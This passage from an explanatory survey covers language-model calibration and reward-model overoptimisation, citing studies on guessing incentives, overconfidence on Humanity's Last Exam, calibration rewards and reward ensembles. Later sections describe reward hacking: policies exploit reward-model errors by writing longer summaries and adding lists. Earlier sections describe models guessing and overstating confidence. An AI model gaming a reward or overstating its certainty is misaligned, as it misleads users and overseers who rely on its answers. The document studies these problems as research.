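of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 60% of the time. A reward of one point per correct answer therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Maximum likelihood would heavily penalise this, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of B approaches zero.

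One comparison from Nakkiran and colleagues supports this explanation. They tested three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned by maximum likelihood on example conversations, and one trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. This is a single family of models, but it suggests that the training objective matters more than fine-tuning as such. (The reward can also be wrong in its own right, if it comes from a reward model that prefers confident answers.)

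The same reward discourages a model from admitting ignorance. An answer with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining, so optimising a model for these benchmarks trains it to guess.

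They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of two points, but its formula gives three. With a penalty of two, guessing would already pay at 67%.) This scoring would remove the incentive to guess blindly, though it tests confidence only at the chosen threshold.

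### More confidence in the same answer

The chat format has a further effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave each model an MMLU question with a proposed answer, placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They repeated this for all four options, so the answers placed in the model's turn included ones it would not have chosen.

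All six models were more confident when the answer was presented as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.2 showed differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same tendency on maths problems and open-ended questions, so it is not limited to multiple-choice questions. If the models' main tendency were to please the user, we would expect the opposite result.

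The obvious remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's message before asking about it, which lowered the ECE on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the measure. However, almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved the ECE, because confidence was far too high to begin with. Only one of the four options is correct, so the confidences should add up to 100%, but they added up to 198% to 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's. The paper's plots also show little separation between correct and incorrect answers, so the change of format seems to reduce confidence in both rather than help the models identify their mistakes. It is still worth trying because it requires no training.

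### Very hard questions as a distribution shift

A model's confidence can be nearly right on ordinary questions but badly wrong on hard ones. A model that always states 90% confidence is well calibrated on a test where it gets 90% of the answers right, so that test would not reveal its overconfidence on harder questions. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) compared 36 combinations of model and dataset in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* and found that two standard confidence measures became much worse calibrated as accuracy fell.

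Humanity's Last Exam, an extreme case, consists of 2,500 expert-written questions at the frontier of human knowledge. Scale Labs, part of one of the organisations behind it, explains that the exam's calibration error uses the confidence the model states. The measure resembles the ECE, but squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root of the average. The table combines results for text-only questions from the exam's paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), with Scale AI's leaderboard of 1 May 2026, as reproduced in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

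| Model | Date | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2025 | 2.3% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Early 2025 | 4.6% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Early 2025 | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini (high) | Early 2025 | 13.4% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.5 | May 2026 | 24.4% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51% |

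Calibration errors have fallen a lot, but much of the drop comes from higher accuracy. A model that states 90% confidence on every question has a calibration error of 85% if it gets 5% right and 45% if it gets 45% right, though it is no more cautious. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose by 42 points and calibration error fell by 36, so there is no sign of greater caution. GPT-5.4 Pro is slightly less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet its calibration error is 13 points lower, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. In 2025, too, the more accurate model did not always have the lower error, as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 show. In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues noted in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* that o3 and o4-mini had clearly lower calibration errors than their predecessors.

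Two features of the exam make models look more overconfident than they are. First, the organisers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, and even a well-calibrated model looks overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. This selection mainly affects the early figures. Second, the answer key contains mistakes. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, according to an earlier version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

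*HLE-Verified* (2026) measured the effect of correcting the faulty questions and answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33% to 43% and its calibration error fell from 45% to 36%. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 25% to 36% and its calibration error fell from 56% to 46%. Some of the models' correct answers had apparently been marked wrong. But calibration errors of 36% and 46% are still very large, so most of the measured overconfidence was real.

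No comparable calibration errors seem to be public for models released later in 2026. Scale Labs reports 53.2% accuracy for Gemini 4 Argon on Diamond, a refined version of the exam, but its summary of the results omits calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Later models may well be better calibrated, but higher accuracy is poor evidence of it.

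### Corrections fitted on other questions

Developers can correct a classifier's confidence with a temperature fitted on held-out data, but a language model receives many kinds of questions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a correction fitted on general instructions and answers (the Alpaca dataset) would work on multiple-choice exams. It also proposed CALM, which fine-tunes the model to fit the training answers while adjusting a scale and an offset for each token to make predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible. The table gives the ECE on the exams.

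| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

Temperature scaling made two of the four models less well calibrated than they were with their raw probabilities. Fitting the temperature on exam questions instead gave an ECE below 0.06 for every model, so the method failed because the original fitting questions differed from the test questions.

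CALM improved calibration in all four models, but it reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6% and Llama's average on five other benchmarks from 72.8% to 67.0%. CALM's ECE was higher on Llama (0.175) and much higher on Mistral (0.253) when training used exam questions instead of Alpaca, although this should have made the task easier. That is hard to explain if the method learns how accurate a model is. Its calibration goal only rewards spread-out predictions and doesn't depend on the right answers, so it provides no direct signal of when confidence is low enough. Jin and colleagues also report that results vary more between runs for Llama and Mistral than for the other models.

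For free-text answers, with training on one set of trivia questions (PopQA) and testing on another (TriviaQA), CALM lowered the average calibration error of agreement from 0.085 to 0.067. Nearly all of the improvement came from Vicuna and Mistral, while OLMo's error rose very slightly.

Zollo and colleagues' method, binary agreement, also works without correct answers. It draws two answers to each question in an unlabelled set and records only whether they match. Suppose the model's token probabilities average about 90% on 100 questions, and the second answer matches the first on 70 of them. The method then replaces 90% with 70%. It fits a rising curve through many such comparisons, and afterwards needs only one answer per question. A second version first learns a better score from the network's internal signals, then fits the curve to that score.

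The table gives the average ECE, now measured against the correct answers, for models that reason before answering. For the last column, the researchers drew 100 new answers to each test question and used their agreement directly as the confidence.

| Test questions | Token probabilities | Curve on token probabilities | Curve on learned score | 100 new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in fitting | 0.197 | 0.069 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
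| Other languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| Another maths dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Another question-answering dataset | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

Both versions worked well without a shift and helped with new languages. But when the maths dataset changed, the curve on token probabilities did worse than no correction, and the learned score barely helped. The same token probability evidently corresponds to different levels of agreement on different datasets. Drawing 100 new answers avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on other questions, but it takes far too much compute for most uses.

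Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that if a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, both its agreement and its corrected confidence will be high. The good results on maths may also depend on the sampling temperature. Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made agreement poorly calibrated on maths, but they tested other models and sampled at temperature 1. Zollo and colleagues sampled the comparison answers at 0.7, which makes answers agree more often and could offset underconfidence.

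### Proper scores as rewards

If a reward for correct answers causes overconfidence, one can change the reward. Damani and others did this in 2025 with reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and receives

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the best confidence to state is the true probability p that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This still increases with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first c, a model could earn the maximum by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0% confidence.

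*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compares RLCR with a new method, also called CALIBER, on two models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. In CALIBER, the model states one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The first is trained to match the share of several attempts at the question that succeed, because no answer exists yet. The second is trained to match whether the answer given is right. All the training questions were maths problems with numerical answers, but the tests also included GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table gives the ECE of the final stated confidence.

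| Test questions | 7B: correctness only | 7B: RLCR | 7B: CALIBER | 30B: correctness only | 30B: RLCR | 30B: CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

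Training with a reward only for correctness made stated confidence almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on the maths problems. For the 7B model, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.644 before this training to 0.502. It rose to 0.753 with RLCR and 0.806 with CALIBER.

The gains from a proper score partly carry over to new tasks. Both methods had a lower ECE than correctness-only training in every test. Matching each number to its own target seems to help most on unfamiliar questions. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 7B model's ECE on maths fell slightly, to 0.024, but both models' ECE rose on the other three datasets. The 30B model's ECE on GPQA rose from 0.025 to 0.143.

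Part of the improvement on new tasks comes from a better average level of confidence rather than better judgement about individual answers. On GPQA, the 7B model with CALIBER was right 38.2% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.246. Stating 38.2% confidence for every answer would have scored slightly better, at 0.236, although that accuracy isn't known in advance. The 30B model with CALIBER scored 0.205, better than the 0.244 it would have got by always stating its average accuracy. RLCR also left the 30B model much less accurate on GPQA, at 42.8%, compared with 59.9% after correctness-only training and 58.0% with CALIBER.

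On SimpleQA, both models answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. Even with CALIBER, their average stated confidence was probably around 35% for one and 45% for the other. The calibration reward, like the likelihood, is an average over the training questions, and none of those asked for obscure facts. Adding such questions to the training set would be a natural next step, but it would work only where a program can check the answers, which is easy for maths and trivia but much harder for most of what people ask an assistant.

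## Reward models that overrate the outputs optimised against them

When no program can check an assistant's answers, developers collect human judgements on pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the assistant, called the policy in reinforcement learning, to get high scores from the reward model. This produces an unusual distribution shift, because training steers the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

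### Fitting scores to comparisons

A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Maximum likelihood training picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The gap of 1.5 gives A a probability of 82%. The pair adds 0.20 to the loss if the person chose A, and 1.70 if the person chose B.

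If three quarters of people would choose A over B, the correct gap between their rewards is log 3, or about 1.10. But with only one recorded choice per pair, a flexible network can keep lowering its training loss by widening the gap. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual labels are the same for a 51% preference and a 99% preference, which harms calibration.

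The likelihood used to train a reward model on pairs of answers depends only on the difference between the two scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves this likelihood unchanged, so scores from separately trained reward models are not comparable. They set the constant with a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

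### How optimisation finds the errors

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ initial policy).

The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's initial probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). With β = 0.5, if the reward model overrates one answer by two points, that answer becomes about 55 (e^4) times as likely relative to the others as it should be.

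Best-of-n sampling also favours overrated answers, even when the reward model's errors are pure noise. In the table, an answer's true quality and the reward model's error are independent and standard normal, and the score is their sum. In the last column, one answer in 1,000 instead has a true quality of −2 and a score of 8.

| n | Score of the chosen answer | Its true quality | True quality with rare bad answers |
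|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |

The reward model is unbiased on a random answer but overrates the best of 100 by 1.77 points. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both averages are zero, the expected true quality is

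score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

With this kind of error alone, true quality keeps rising with n, but more slowly than the score. True quality falls in the last column because a set of 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of containing a bad one. A test set of 1,000 comparisons would contain only about two bad answers, so they would barely affect the reward model's measured accuracy.

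### A stand-in for human judgement

Measuring this effect with people would take a great many judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, kept 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy.

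The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score followed

- d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

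Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise more. The KL penalty, like early stopping, limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, a proxy may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer. Their experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want, and they caution that the results could apply less well to human judgements if the proxy and gold models share errors.

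Later theory complicates the use of √KL as a measure of progress. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the largest possible gain in the optimised reward is β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the original and optimised models. When the original model's scores are normally distributed, this formula gives exactly the √KL growth predicted by an earlier rule. The paper presents its result as disproving that rule, but the rule still holds in this special case.

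### Averages, minimums and penalties

Ensembles improved image classifiers under shift, and Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried them on reward models. They compared three ways of combining the members' scores:

- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean − λ × the variance between members.

Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all give a second answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5. But its score is −2 under the minimum and 0 under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, while the second answer scores 1.5 under both, so the second answer ranks higher under either rule.

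Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and five proxy models that differed only in the random seeds used after pretraining. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. For best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% without flipped labels and 75% with them. They found no overoptimisation when they used the ensemble's minimum score or penalised its variance, but they did find it when they used the mean score with flipped labels.

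The improvement on individual prompts was smaller than the 75% figure suggests. On the noisy data, with proxies of 44 million parameters, the answers chosen by the ensembles had higher gold scores than those chosen by a single proxy only about 58% of the time.

In reinforcement learning, using the minimum of the ensemble's rewards or penalising their variance reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With flipped labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. These experiments measure final reward and do not test whether the variance matches the size of the members' errors.

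### Errors that all the members share

Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained network may make similar mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five networks with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuning each network five times on human comparisons. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

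The reward models differed much more on optimised summaries than on random ones. When one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. For summaries picked at random, all three averages were 0.67. Two models with different pretraining agreed on the best of 16 summaries only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two models with the same pretraining.

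Separate pretraining therefore makes an ensemble more useful. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a larger reward model rated the chosen summary above one from the unoptimised policy. The win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for the mean of five with shared pretraining, and 90.0% for the mean of five pretrained separately. The larger model had trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it might have the same faults. A language model that had not trained on those comparisons also rated the ensembles' results higher, but its ratings showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

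Some faults persisted with every ensemble. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the assistant comparisons, but about half of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning. Policies trained for general summary quality doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the source, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

An invented example shows how the members of an ensemble can agree and all be wrong. Suppose every summary in the comparisons has 20 to 40 words, and people prefer the longer ones. Five reward models each learn to add about 0.05 points per word, with a standard deviation of 0.005 between them. They then score a 140-word summary about five points higher than a 40-word one, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance is 0.25, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts only 0.125 points. Even the lowest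 of the five models typically adds 4.4 points. The training data contain no 140-word summaries that could correct these scores, and more comparisons within the same length range would only make the models agree more closely.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion than Coste and colleagues, who found that conservative rules practically eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. Coste and colleagues' gold model, whose scores served as the true reward, may explain part of the difference. If it also overrated long answers or lists, its scores would not fall when a policy exploited that fault. Eisenstein and colleagues checked the text itself for such patterns.

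### Calibration on fixed and changing answers

Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules are versions of one formula,

−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where the expectation runs over the possible rewards. It approaches the mean when β is large and the minimum when β is small. For the disputed answer it gives 1.8 at β = 10, −0.4 at β = 1 and −1.8 at β = 0.1. For normally distributed rewards it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which gives λ a definite value. Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks the reward model's real uncertainty. With five members, the variance estimate itself has a typical error of about 71%. The paper contains no experiments.

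*RewardUQ* (2026) measured the calibration of several methods, including ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. When it compared two network sizes in detail, all the methods had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. In its wider tests, no method was consistently best, and the size and prior training of the underlying network mattered more than the method. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a larger improvement on the same benchmark, from an ECE of 0.267 for its baseline to 0.106 and 0.052 for its two probabilistic reward models. Accuracy also rose from 70% to 81% and 91%, which may account for much of the drop in ECE.

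RewardBench is a fixed collection of answers, so these results do not show that reward models are calibrated on answers that a policy has learned to write for a high score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a form of conformal prediction with held-out data from the training distribution, and acknowledges that its estimates may become unreliable if the distribution shifts severely during policy training.

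Corrections can also fail on harder problems. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, consistently overestimated that chance. The paper's recalibration method brought the average error close to zero, but competing corrections performed poorly on competition maths problems outside the distribution used for fitting.

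In November 2026, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* measured calibration on the policy's own answers during reinforcement learning. It compared the rewards for the 25,600 answers in each run with an answer key that neither reward model had used. The new reward had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.141 and 0.106 for an ordinary judge built on the same network. The new reward's average never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap did not grow. These results are much more direct evidence than a benchmark score, but they come from a small policy with 1.7 billion parameters and questions with known answers. The better reward only partly led to a better policy, because on some groups of answers neither reward gave a useful training signal.

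### Penalties for unfamiliar answers, and new comparisons

A penalty can also target unfamiliar answers directly, whether or not several reward models disagree about them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network P to predict the reward model's internal features T on typical answers. They then select the answer with the highest value of

r(x, y) − λ|P(x, y) − T(x, y)|².

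The prediction error should be large for answers unlike those used to train P. P was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but was also tested on harder maths (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). The table gives the accuracy of the best of 512 answers.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
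| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on BBH-Hard peaked at 17.3% and then fell as more samples were drawn. The penalty prevents much of this decline. However, choosing the answer with the smallest penalty works nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the other two datasets, even though it uses only the reward model's features and not its score. Most of the gain therefore comes from avoiding unusual answers, and the reward model's scores reduce accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy, so the results do not show whether the penalised scores are calibrated.

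Another approach is to update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to write. This improved final performance on summarisation and chat. But reweighting does not add judgements about kinds of answers that the comparisons never included.

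New human comparisons of the policy's latest answers can correct a reward model that overrates them. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of collecting these comparisons in k rounds, assuming that a and b stay constant and each round covers an equal share of the distance d. The final true reward would be b × d × log k higher than with a single round. At the distance where a single round reaches its peak, three rounds would slightly more than double the true reward. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.
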